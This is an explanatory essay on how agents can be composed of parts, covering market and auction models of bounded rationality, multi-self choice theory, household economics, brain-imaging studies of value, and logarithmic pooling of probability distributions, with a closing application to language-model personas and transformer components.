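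*Logical Induction* (2016) requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market, which roughly means making unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the theorem that a computer can calculate prices that meet this condition. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only on proof would measure whether a statement is provable. Garrabrant induction therefore also takes into account which combinations of statements could be true together, so unprovable statements may still have a positive price.

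### Why overbidding doesn't pay

Garrabrant induction produces beliefs but not decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses an auction to make decisions. The parts are hypotheses about how to act. For each decision, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. Its bid is the promised reward, capped at its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward the option actually brings.

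Suppose a boastful hypothesis has a wealth of 2 and always promises 0.9, but its advice brings only 0.5. An honest rival promises 0.6 and delivers it. If we leave out all other income, the auctions go like this:

| Auction | Boaster's wealth before | Boaster's bid | Winner | Boaster's wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Boaster | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | Boaster | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Boaster | 0.8 |
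| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Boaster | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rival | 0.5 |

The agent as a whole overestimated its rewards by a total of 1.5, which is what the boaster lost. Every overestimate uses up some hypothesis's wealth, so the total overestimate can't exceed the wealth the hypotheses receive. This is the main idea of the proof that such agents don't overestimate their rewards in the long run.

Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round. A hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even one that has lost everything eventually gets another chance. But the amount handed out per round shrinks towards zero, so the average overestimate does too. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, it will in the long run earn at least that much on average. For instance, if an agent keeps choosing between a sure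 0.6 and a bet on a distant binary digit of π that it can't predict, it learns to take the 0.6.

A hypothesis can't gain by overbidding, but it can gain by underbidding. If the honest hypothesis knew that its rival could bid only 0.5, it could bid 0.51, deliver 0.6 and keep the difference. So this auction isn't fully incentive-compatible for parts that can act strategically. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, would also work. In the standard theory, honest bidding is then best in any single auction. A more basic limit is that all the hypotheses bid for the same kind of reward, so they disagree only about how to get it, not about what is worth getting.

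### Bargaining over procedures

Richard Ngo's 2025 proposal, *coalitional agency*, is meant for parts that also disagree about what is worth getting. Ngo rejects weighted sums for the reasons given in the cake example. He suggests that the parts bargain over procedures, which also cover unforeseen decisions. If they bargained over outcomes, they would have to agree in advance on what to do in every possible situation. Under a procedure, Work might control weekdays and Rest might control weekends, or one part might divide up the free time and let the other choose a share. Ngo wants the procedures to be incentive-compatible because the parts can't look up each other's utilities.

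Such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, which makes its choices hard to summarise. Ngo therefore also works from the opposite direction, starting from active inference, in which goals are a kind of prediction that the agent acts to fulfil. The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, with more weight on the more confident ones, but the parts can gain by misreporting. Ngo would use three other mechanisms:

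- Markets for predictions. A part can profit by correcting any price it knows to be wrong, so the parts can specialise.
- Auctions for actions. A part can profit from predicting a single step of a plan, but to carry out the plan it needs control of every step. The auction gives that control to one bidder.
- Votes for values. A market needs some later event to show who was right, and there is no such event for values. Ngo favours random ballots.

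The *coalitional agency hypothesis* is that expected-utility maximisers who bargained ideally over how to make decisions together would, in many cases, choose something like these three mechanisms. We could then call the market's prices the composite agent's beliefs and the result of the vote its goals.

Nobody has proved this, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative. Ngo finds some support in Critch's theorem, where efficient bargaining shifts weight to the parts that predict better. But that theorem is about complete policies and gives no reason to expect auctions or random ballots. Combining the mechanisms also creates a problem. Suppose the vote favours work, and the auction pays bidders according to the vote. The part that wants rest might knowingly overbid for control of an evening, because it gets the rest as well as the payment, and it could keep doing so until its wealth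 ran out.

A critic of Ngo's proposal argued that parts are useful only if they help the whole form accurate beliefs and pursue its goals. A simple chess program that searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions plays well without any subagents. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, but they work together so closely that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. The critic expects any process that selects for success, such as evolution, to turn subagents into components of a machine with one purpose. We could then predict the whole better from its beliefs and goals than from negotiations among its parts.

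Ngo agreed that this is right for an agent that can take everything into account when it plans, as the best chess programs nearly can. Ngo thought that realistic agents fall far short of this, have to keep learning new concepts, and benefit from having parts that think in different terms. One part may be unable to follow another's clever plan but still recognise that such plans tend to fail. The critic later became less confident that the standard theory of belief is complete, but still doubted that coalitions were the right replacement. Another commenter pointed out that a single agent could consult imaginary subagents and do whatever their coalition would endorse, so an agent needn't actually have parts to choose as a coalition would.

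### When interaction looks like maximisation

The critic's prediction that a coalition will end up acting like a single maximiser is true of some unmanaged systems. In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a class of them, called *potential games*. These games have a *potential*, a single function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's utility whenever that player alone changes action. If the number of actions is finite, players who keep making improvements one at a time must eventually reach a point where no single player can raise the potential further, because each improvement raises it.

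The evening turns out to be a potential game if Work controls the first half and Rest controls the second:

| First half | Second half | Work's utility | Rest's utility | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | work | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| work | rest | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| rest | rest | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| rest | work | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Only Rest's action differs between the top two rows. Rest gains 3 by switching to rest, and the potential rises from 6 to 9. Whichever actions the parts start with, they end up working first and resting afterwards. So if each part controls half the evening and does what is best for itself, they get half-and-half, although both would rather toss a coin.

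An observer could describe this person as maximising the potential, although neither part has that goal. The potential also doesn't measure how well the parts do. It is 9 for half-and-half with work first and 0 for half-and-half with rest first, although each part values the two evenings equally. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* makes a similar point about networks of simple agents that each maximise their own utility. Conflicts between the agents generally keep them from finding the arrangement with the highest total utility.

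If all the parts have the same utility function, that function is a potential. Parts that change one at a time can still get stuck below its highest value, as the team that always rested did. Engineers can also create a potential by rewarding each part for the difference its action makes to some overall goal. The parts then need no manager while they act, though someone has to choose the goal beforehand.

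A two-player game has a potential exactly when the players' gains and losses from their own switches add up to zero around every loop, where a loop is a series of alternating switches that returns both players to their starting actions. In the table, the loop that starts in the top row gives 3 − 4 − 5 + 6 = 0. Now suppose the part that controls the first half wants both halves to be the same, and the part that controls the second wants them to differ. Each part can always gain by undoing the effect of the other's last switch, so all four switches in the loop are improvements for the part that makes them. This game has no potential, because a potential would have to rise at every switch and still return to its starting value.

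## What choices and brain measurements reveal about the parts

An observer who sees only how a person spends their evenings can ask how many parts are needed to explain the choices, and whether any choices would disprove a theory of the parts. The observer can't see a potential, a bargain or a manager.

### Counting rankings

Whatever a person with a single ranking chooses from a long list, they also choose from any shorter list that includes it. Someone could break this rule badly by choosing half-and-half from the full list of three evenings, but rejecting it when the only alternative is working and again when the only alternative is resting. Between working and resting, this person chooses working.

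Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, explain such choices with several rankings, each of which governs some of the lists. Every choice must be the best available option in at least one ranking. Two rankings are enough here:

- half-and-half, then working, then resting
- resting, then working, then half-and-half

The first ranking explains the choice from the full list and the choice of working over resting. The second explains why half-and-half loses in both pairs. Neither ranking puts working first, so we wouldn't guess from them that the person has a part like Work.

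N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any choices among N options, so two are enough for three options. The proof starts with an option b that the person doesn't choose from the full list. Each other option heads one ranking, with b second. If the person chooses something other than b from a list, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If they choose b, at least one option is missing from the list, and the ranking headed by a missing option explains the choice, because b comes next.

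Since some set of rankings always works, Kalai and colleagues propose looking at the smallest number of rankings needed. Sometimes this number fits intuition. A diner might order chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs, perhaps because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen. Two rankings explain this, one for each kind of restaurant. But as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) therefore calls the number a poor way to tell patterns apart.

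The count is especially misleading when someone compromises. If a voter always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale, explaining those choices would take more than 9,400 rankings for 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation may be that the voter tries to balance two opposed considerations. Their method can't detect this balancing because it explains each choice with a single ranking.

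### When the rule is known but the number of selves isn't

Even if we know the exact rule by which the parts combine their preferences, it typically has no testable implications unless we limit the number of selves. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) proved this in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* for rules that combine several utility functions in a way that can depend on which options are available.

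For example, suppose each self gives 10 to the best option on the list and 0 to the worst, with the others in proportion, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Five selves can then produce the strange choices above:

| | Working | Resting | Half-and-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two selves | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Each of two other selves | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Fifth self | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **21** | **36** |

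Half-and-half wins when the full list of options is available. When only two options are available, each self gives 10 to the one it prefers and 0 to the other, so the majority decides. Working and resting then each beat half-and-half 30 to 20, and working beats resting by the same score.

Two selves couldn't do this. With two selves, working can beat half-and-half only if neither self prefers half-and-half, and then half-and-half can't beat working when the full list of options is available either.

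Ambrus and Rozen measure irrationality by counting violations of the consistency rule. The example has two violations, because half-and-half wins on the full list but loses in both pairs. The number of selves needed grows at most in proportion to the number of violations. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), found that five selves per violation are generally enough, under an extra assumption about the scale of the utilities. Roughly, one self accounts for the consistent choices, and a small group of selves corrects each violation. Each group is chosen so that its members' influence cancels out wherever no correction is needed. A finite set of lists allows only finitely many violations, so enough selves can explain any choices from those lists.

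The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum with fixed weights, because such a sum is itself a utility function and so never violates the consistency rule, however many selves contribute to it. Even with the theorem, choices can refute a theory that fixes the number of selves, as the choices above can refute de Clippel and Eliaz's two-self fallback rule.

### Two criteria or one distracted person

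*Shortlisting* also uses exactly two criteria, but applies them in order. The person first removes every option that is worse than another on the first criterion, then chooses from the rest by the second. Choices made this way can form a cycle. For example, a person might drop going out whenever resting is available, and otherwise like going out best, then working, then resting. In pairs, they choose working over resting, resting over going out, and going out over working. From all three, they choose working.

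Shortlisting can't explain why someone would choose half-and-half from the full list but choose working or resting over it in a pair. The first criterion would have to remove both working and resting from the full list. It can't do this by ranking half-and-half above them, because half-and-half loses to each in a pair, so it would have to rank working above resting and resting above working.

But a person with a single ranking could make either set of choices by overlooking some options. The first person might like working best, then resting, then going out, but forget about working when the only alternative is going out. The second might like half-and-half best but think of it only when both other evenings are available.

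In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) compared the two kinds of explanation using experiments in which people chose from 11 lists drawn from four options, or 16 lists drawn from five. Most people's choices fitted a single ranking perfectly. Among the rest, limited attention explained the choices of more people than shortlisting did, but it also fitted more randomly generated choices, so fitting people's choices is weaker evidence for it.

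Even when a model fits a person's choices well, we may learn little about the parts. The cycle above, together with the choice of working when all three options are available, is compatible with 12 different pairs of shortlisting criteria. For some people in the experiments, Akgün and Gerasimou found thousands of explanations that fitted perfectly. They narrow these down by preferring explanations closer to ordinary rationality, but that is a choice about how to interpret the person. We must make a similar choice among the many ways to factor one probability distribution into parts.

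### Couples and their shopping

In a household, we at least know how many people there are. The economist Pierre-André Chiappori's *collective model* assumes only that each member has a utility function and that the household's decisions are Pareto efficient. A couple then maximises a weighted sum of their two utilities, with weights that can change with prices and incomes. If the weights were fixed, the couple would behave like a single agent.

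Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what this implies for spending. Economists use a table called the *Slutsky matrix* to record how purchases of each good respond to the price of each good, after compensating the household for the change in its purchasing power. For a single agent, the matrix is symmetric. The effect of the price of tea on purchases of coffee equals the effect of the price of coffee on purchases of tea. For a couple, the matrix has the form

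S = Σ + u vᵀ.

Here Σ is symmetric and describes how the couple would respond to price changes if each member's influence stayed the same. The list v gives the effect of each price on the balance of influence, and u gives the effect of a shift in influence on purchases of each good. A shift in influence changes purchases in the same proportions whichever price causes it, so the second term has *rank one*, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column. In a household with three members, influence can shift in two independent ways, so the second term can have rank two.

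Browning and Chiappori tested these conditions on Canadian household surveys. They rejected the single-agent model for couples but not for people living alone, and didn't reject the collective model for couples. But their tests assumed a particular formula for demand, and a wrong formula could make a correct theory fail the tests.

*Revealed preference* tests don't need a formula. For instance, one week fruit costs $1 and beer $2, and a couple buys two pieces of fruit and four beers. The next week the prices swap, and they buy four pieces of fruit and two beers. They spend $10 each week, but the other week's basket would have cost only $8. No single agent who prefers more to less would do this, because each basket would have to be better than the other. A couple might, if the beer drinker had more say in the first week and the fruit lover in the second.

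Even so, a couple's purchases could refute the collective model. If one member prefers basket A to basket C and the other prefers B to C, buying C when they can afford A and B together would contradict the model.

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, applied such tests to Russian households, with eight observations of each household's spending on 21 goods. All 108 single people passed the single-agent test, but 31 of 148 couples failed it. All the couples passed the collective test. Cherchye and colleagues also tried stricter versions, in which the members divide the budget in fixed proportions but can swap shares between observations. To see how demanding each version was, they simulated households that spent their money at random:

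| Division of the budget | Couples that failed | Random households that failed | Random samples with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 (same as a single agent) | 31 of 148 | 12.6% | 100% |
| 45–55 | 1 of 148 | 4.1% | 99.9% |
| 40–60 | 0 of 148 | 2.2% | 96.3% |
| All to one member | 0 of 148 | 0.05% | 7.5% |

In the last row, one member decides everything, but it can be a different member each time. All the couples passed this test, but so did every household in more than 92% of the random samples, so the result is almost no evidence that couples take turns deciding. The general collective model's test is even easier to pass. The 40–60 version has much better support, because a random sample would almost always have included a failure. The single-agent model does badly, because real couples failed its test more often than random households did.

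Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, found a similar pass rate in Dutch data on three goods over three years. Of 605 couples, 598 passed the collective test. But only 380 of 463 single people passed the single-agent test, so changing tastes or errors may also explain some of the couples' failures.

Hubner mainly tested whether people in couples have the same preferences as people who live alone. Economists often assume this so that they can study the members of a couple separately. Hubner strongly rejected the assumption in the Dutch data, but in the Russian data rejected it at the usual 5% level for only two of ten combinations of years. The Spanish results were also mixed, and came from at most 15 single people at a time. If the assumption is wrong, we can't learn what a member of a couple wants by studying similar single people.

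An experiment can avoid this problem by observing the same people alone and together. In *Feed the children* (Cherchye, Chiappori and colleagues, 2021), 424 married couples in Nairobi divided money between themselves and nutritious meals for one of their children, first as individuals and then jointly, or the reverse. The results strongly supported both individual rationality and cooperation. But not all households are efficient. In the 1990s the economist Christopher Udry found that farming households in Burkina Faso used less labour and fertiliser on plots that women controlled than on similar plots that men controlled. They could have grown more by spreading these inputs more evenly, and this inefficiency contradicts the collective model. Nobody can run the Nairobi experiment on Work and Rest, because neither ever chooses alone.

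### When a crowd behaves like one agent

The restrictions on households weaken as the number of members grows, and they almost disappear when there are enough members. In a market where people trade goods they own for others, the *excess demand* for a good is the amount people want minus the amount they own. Each person's purchases must be worth as much as their sales, so the total value of all excess demands is zero, a result called *Walras' law*.

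Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, showed that at any given prices, a group of utility maximisers can have any excess demands, changing with prices at any rates, that are consistent with Walras' law. In 1974 Gérard Debreu proved the best-known version, which economists call the *Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem*. It says that as long as no price gets too close to zero, any continuous function of relative prices that obeys Walras' law is the excess demand of some group with as many consumers as goods. Mantel (1975), in *Implications of Microeconomic Theory for Community Excess Demand Functions*, surveyed and extended such results.

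Crowds can behave so differently from individuals because prices affect people's wealth. A higher fruit price makes fruit growers richer, and if they like fruit, they may buy so much more of it that total demand rises. The theorem relies on our freedom to choose what everyone likes and owns. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory becomes testable again if we also observe individual incomes.

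The economist William Gorman had found in 1953 when total demand depends only on total income, however people divide it. The condition is that, at any given prices, everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Person i's demand then has the form

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ,

where p stands for the prices and mᵢ for the person's income. The term aᵢ can differ between people, but b can't. If Alice and Bob each spend half of any extra income on food, moving $10 from Alice to Bob lowers her food spending by $5 and raises his by $5. If Bob spends only a fifth of it on food, their total food spending falls by $3. Rich and poor people usually spend extra money differently, so the condition rarely holds exactly.

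A group can also behave like one consumer because it has a manager. Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1956 that a family will do so if it always redistributes its income to maximise a single measure of the family's welfare. Total spending doesn't distinguish this family from a group that meets Gorman's condition, so we have to see what each member consumes. If we moved $10 from Alice to Bob, a manager would move it back and each of them would consume what they did before. Without a manager, Bob would consume more and Alice less.

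### One value signal or two

Brain scans might offer such a view inside a person. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity in each area of the brain. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller gift certificate and a larger, later one. The certificates were worth $5 to $40, and the earlier one came the same day, in two weeks or in a month. The ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and other areas associated with reward were more active when one option was available that day. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were active during all the choices, and relatively more active when people chose the later reward. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system responds mainly to immediate rewards, while another evaluates rewards at any delay.

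However, a reward today is usually worth more to people than the same reward later. A single system that tracked value would therefore also be more active when an immediate reward was available. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in 2007 with ten people. The immediate option was always $20, while the other ranged from about $20 to $110 and came after six hours to 180 days. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to estimate how quickly rewards lost value with delay. If someone's choices show that $60 in 100 days is worth $20 now, a value signal should be equally strong for both. Activity in the areas that McClure's team had linked to immediate rewards followed the value of the delayed option, and fell with delay at about the rate that each person's choices implied.

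The follow-up studies also disagreed. In 2007 McClure's team gave thirsty people small amounts of juice or water, and again found that reward areas were more active when a drink was available at once. The difference disappeared when the earliest drink was ten minutes away. But in 2010 Kable and Glimcher found that activity in these areas did not depend on whether an immediate reward was available, and that it tracked the value of both immediate and delayed rewards. A 2013 analysis of 206 studies by Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Kable found that the ventral striatum and part of the medial prefrontal cortex track the value of many kinds of reward. This makes it hard to believe that these areas respond only to immediate rewards.

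Other brain areas may still have a separate role. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned 37 dieters in 2009. The value signal reflected both health and taste in those who resisted unhealthy food, but only taste in the others. A lateral prefrontal area was more active when people resisted, and seemed to influence the signal. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of the rewards didn't change. This is stronger evidence than a scan because the researchers changed the area's activity and observed the effect on choices.

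All these results depend on difficult statistical analysis. In a 2020 project, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans of 108 people considering gambles. For five hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant result. Results from experiments with 10 or 14 people deserve at least as much caution.

Even a perfect scan of these areas might not show whether there is a manager. Two value systems could compete without one, like Bénabou and Pycia's Planner and Doer, or a third component could control both. A single value signal could come from a manager's calculation or from a compromise the parts reached elsewhere in the brain. It could also be a mixture of separate signals, since each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

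Grayot (2019) argues in *From selves to systems* that models with several agents are often ambiguous about what their "selves" and "systems" are, which can lead to misunderstanding. A brain area can help a person wait without having a goal of its own, so the lateral prefrontal cortex may resemble Thaler and Shefrin's planner without being one. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* points out that a bargain among successive selves, like Ainslie's, requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. Figner's experiment also fits such a bargain if the pulses made it harder for people to take their later choices into account.

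## A rule of composition that works at every level

Kulveit wanted a theory that uses the same kind of object for a composite agent and for its parts. Lee and colleagues do this by treating every agent as a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes. They borrow from active inference the idea that an agent predicts the outcomes it aims to bring about. An agent that wants to stroke a cat assigns a high probability to stroking one, and acts by drawing an outcome at random from its distribution.

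An agent's welfare from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Welfare is 0 for an outcome the agent considers certain and increasingly negative for less likely ones. Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of the text in their training data.

### Two ways to average

Suppose Work and Rest both want to go out this evening but have different second choices:

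| | Going out | Working | Resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Rest | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the parts' probabilities. With equal weights, it gives (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The person would get the same probabilities by picking a part at random and letting it decide, much as in random ballot voting.

Lee and colleagues instead add up the parts' welfares, as Harsanyi did with utilities. If the weights β₁, …, βₙ add up to one, the composite's welfare from an outcome o is

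U(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o).

To turn these welfares back into probabilities, we reverse the logarithm by raising e to the power of each one, and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *logarithmic pool*,

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is the total before rescaling. In the example, going out gets √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.90, while working and resting each get √(0.07 × 0.03) ≈ 0.046. These add up to 0.992, and dividing by that gives about (0.908, 0.046, 0.046).

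Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool gives every part with positive weight a kind of veto. If one such part assigns an outcome a probability of zero, so does the pool, whatever probabilities the others assign.

The choice of the logarithm matters. A scoring rule is *proper* if honest forecasts get the best expected score, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites a result by Neyman and Roughgarden that every proper rule has its own way of pooling forecasts. The logarithmic score leads to the logarithmic pool, and a quadratic score leads to the linear pool.

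We can also apply the method to the original evening table, treating its utilities as welfares. With equal weights, working, resting and half-and-half score 5, 4 and 3.5. Harsanyi's composite would always choose to work. The logarithmic pool works with probability 63%, rests with probability 23% and does half of each with probability 14%. If we doubled every utility in the table, the probability of working would rise to 84%. Doubling an agent's utilities changes nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but here it describes an agent that chooses its favourite option more reliably. This puts the parts' utilities on a common scale, but only by assuming that an agent that chooses its favourite more consistently cares more about it.

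### Evidence before or after pooling

Statisticians also like the logarithmic pool because it gives the same result whether we update before or after pooling. Suppose Work puts the chance of rain at 80% and Rest puts it at 20%, so their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool has even odds. Then dark clouds appear, which are four times as likely if it is going to rain as if it isn't. If the parts update first, their odds become 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their pool has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Pooling first and then updating also gives 4 to 1. The linear pool gives 72% if the parts update first and 80% if they pool first.

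A pooling rule is *externally Bayesian* if updating on shared evidence gives the same answer before or after pooling. Christian Genest studied this axiom in the 1980s, and *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Madansky with proposing it. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that the logarithmic pool satisfies the axiom when its weights add up to one. It is the only rule that does so if, apart from the final rescaling, the pool's probability for an outcome can depend only on the outcome and the probabilities the parts give it. Shared evidence never changes the parts' weights in a logarithmic pool, but it can in a linear pool.

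The axiom covers only evidence that all the parts share, as *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out. Suppose Work and Rest both start with even odds of rain, and each independently sees a sign that is four times as likely if it is going to rain. A single agent who had seen both signs would have odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The logarithmic pool stays at 4 to 1 because it averages the parts' evidence, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes, instead of adding it up. So if each part of a mind has its own senses or memories, the pool will be less confident than it should be.

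### When every part gains

Lee and colleagues measure what part i gains by joining the composite with its *welfare gap*,

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is the part's expected welfare under the pool, and the second is its expected welfare under its own distribution. When Work and Rest both want to go out, each gains about 0.006. Compared with Work's own distribution, the pool moves some probability from working to going out, which raises Work's expected welfare by 0.0194, and some from working to resting, which lowers it by 0.0137. Rest gains and loses the same amounts, with working and resting swapped.

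We can rewrite the gap as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

Here H is *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the pool is from the part's distribution. For Work, the gain is 0.386 − 0.372 − 0.008 = 0.006. The divergence is never negative, so a part can gain only if the pool is less spread out than the part's own distribution.

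This rules out joint gains under the linear pool. The average of the parts' distributions has an entropy at least as high as the average of their entropies, so the part with the lowest entropy can't gain, and it loses if the parts differ at all. In the example, the linear pool leaves the probability of going out at 0.90, and Work and Rest each lose about 0.017. Ngo favours random ballots for settling values in his account of coalitional agency, which would therefore fail this test if the parts drew their votes from their distributions.

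Two parts that disagree can't both gain under the logarithmic pool either if there are only two outcomes. If part i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gap is

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)),

and x always lies between the two parts' probabilities. Suppose one part puts the probability of working at 0.9 and another at 0.6. The pool puts it at 0.786, so the less decided part gains 0.075 and the more decided one loses 0.25. If the parts favour different outcomes, both lose.

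Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, any number of parts can all gain, for any weights that don't give one part everything. In their construction, the parts share a favourite but have different second choices, and each part assigns a tiny probability to the others' second choices. For instance, if Work's distribution is (0.989999, 0.01, 0.000001) and Rest's is the same with the last two numbers swapped, the pool assigns probability 0.9998 to going out, and each part gains 0.044. The tiny probabilities nearly eliminate both second choices from the pool, so almost all the probability goes to the shared favourite.

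These gains depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we count working and resting as one outcome, staying in, both parts have the distribution (0.90, 0.10), and so does their pool. The gains disappear, although nothing about the evening has changed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the general problem. With the linear pool, we get the same result whether we merge outcomes before or after pooling, but with the logarithmic pool we can't count on this. The only externally Bayesian rule for which the order never matters is adopting one part's distribution.

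Some groups of parts can never all gain. Suppose Work gives working a probability of 0.8 and the other two evenings 0.1 each, while Rest gives resting 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Work gains only if the pool gives working more than 0.8, and Rest gains only if it gives resting more than 0.8. Two probabilities in the same pool can't both exceed 0.8, so Work and Rest can't both gain, whatever the weights. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of parts with different strong favourites. Their proof assumes every weight is above some minimum, but the argument about favourites doesn't need this assumption.

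### Splitting a part

We can replace a part with several smaller ones without changing the person's distribution, as long as the smaller parts split the original's weight between them and their pooled distribution matches the original's. As in the weighted version of Nash's bargaining solution, this works because the weights are exponents. We can therefore pool employees into departments and departments into a firm, or pool all the employees at once, and get the same distribution for the firm.

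However, a part can gain from joining a composite while one of its own subagents loses. Suppose Work, which has half the weight, consists of an ambitious part and a casual part with a quarter each:

| | Going out | Working | Resting | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| Ambitious part of Work | 0.634 | 0.345 | 0.021 | 0.096 |
| Casual part of Work | 0.957 | 0.011 | 0.032 | −0.209 |
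| The whole person | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 | |

The distributions of the two smaller parts pool to exactly Work's distribution, so the person chooses as before. The ambitious part gains because the person goes out much more often than that part would by itself. The casual part loses because the person works more often and goes out less often than that part would by itself.

The pooling rule works at every level of description, but whether every subagent benefits depends on the level. Lee and colleagues prove that any part of any group can be split so that one of the new subagents loses, even if every part of the original group benefits.

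Splitting a part into identical copies trivially preserves the gains. Lee and colleagues also asked whether any distribution could be made from parts that all gain, simply by copying it and changing each copy slightly. They prove that for a fixed pool, sufficiently small changes can't make every part gain, and conclude that this rules out trivial duplication. But the theorem excludes changes that are uncorrelated with the pool's log probabilities, and in some of these cases near-copies can all gain by joining each other. The evening out is such a case, because the parts disagree only about two outcomes to which the pool assigns equal probability. If Work's distribution were (0.90, 0.055, 0.045) and Rest's were (0.90, 0.045, 0.055), each would still gain about 0.0003.

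### Personas and network components

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to language models, whose output is a probability distribution over the next piece of text. Users have found that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt into hostility, which they call the *Waluigi effect* after the video game character Luigi's rival. Suppose the model's distribution is a logarithmic pool of personas, and a developer gives a benevolent persona more weight while keeping the overall distribution almost the same. Lee and colleagues prove that some opposing persona must gain weight to offset this, provided that the change in weight is large enough relative to the permitted change in the distribution and that no similar persona loses weight. They also prove that, for the same small overall change, bringing out a hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad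 outcomes more than reinforcing the benevolent persona alone. This is because bringing out the hostile persona gives the developer a new direction in which to adjust the model. Both results are approximations for small changes. Lee and colleagues caution that the components in their theory need not be interpretable to humans or match any persona or circuit in a trained network.

A follow-up by Ren, Lee and Kondor, *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, measured the welfare gap in real networks. Most language models add up contributions from their internal components, then exponentiate and rescale the totals, so their output is already a logarithmic pool. The researchers divided the components of three models into groups and checked whether every group had a gap of at least zero. Random divisions often passed this test in Llama 3.1 8B, rarely in Pythia 1.4B and never in Gemma 2 2B. A search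 algorithm found divisions that passed in all but one of the cases with trained models. When the researchers scrambled the models' parameters, both methods found almost none.

This is good evidence that training produces the structure the gap measures. Ren and colleagues leave open whether that structure has anything to do with subagents, since it might reflect a more general way the components fit together.

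We can't tell from the output alone which parts make up an agent, because any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability is a logarithmic pool of as many different parts as we like. We can choose all but one of the parts freely and then calculate the last one that gives the required pool. For instance, the person who goes out with probability 0.908 could consist of a recluse with distribution (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) and a party-lover who goes out with probability 0.999. Requiring every part to gain would exclude this pair, since the recluse loses. But it would still allow more than one set of parts, because parts that all gain will still gain after a small enough adjustment.

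### Better off than in charge?

The welfare gap compares belonging to the composite with having complete control of the outcome. This is usually a much more demanding standard than Nash's disagreement point, as the original evening table shows:

| | Work's expected utility | Rest's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Each part in sole control | 9.98 | 7.96 |
| Logarithmic pool with equal weights | 6.85 | 2.27 |
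| Dithering until bedtime | 0 | 0 |

By Lee and colleagues' test, both parts lose by joining. But if they would otherwise dither, both have good reason to join.

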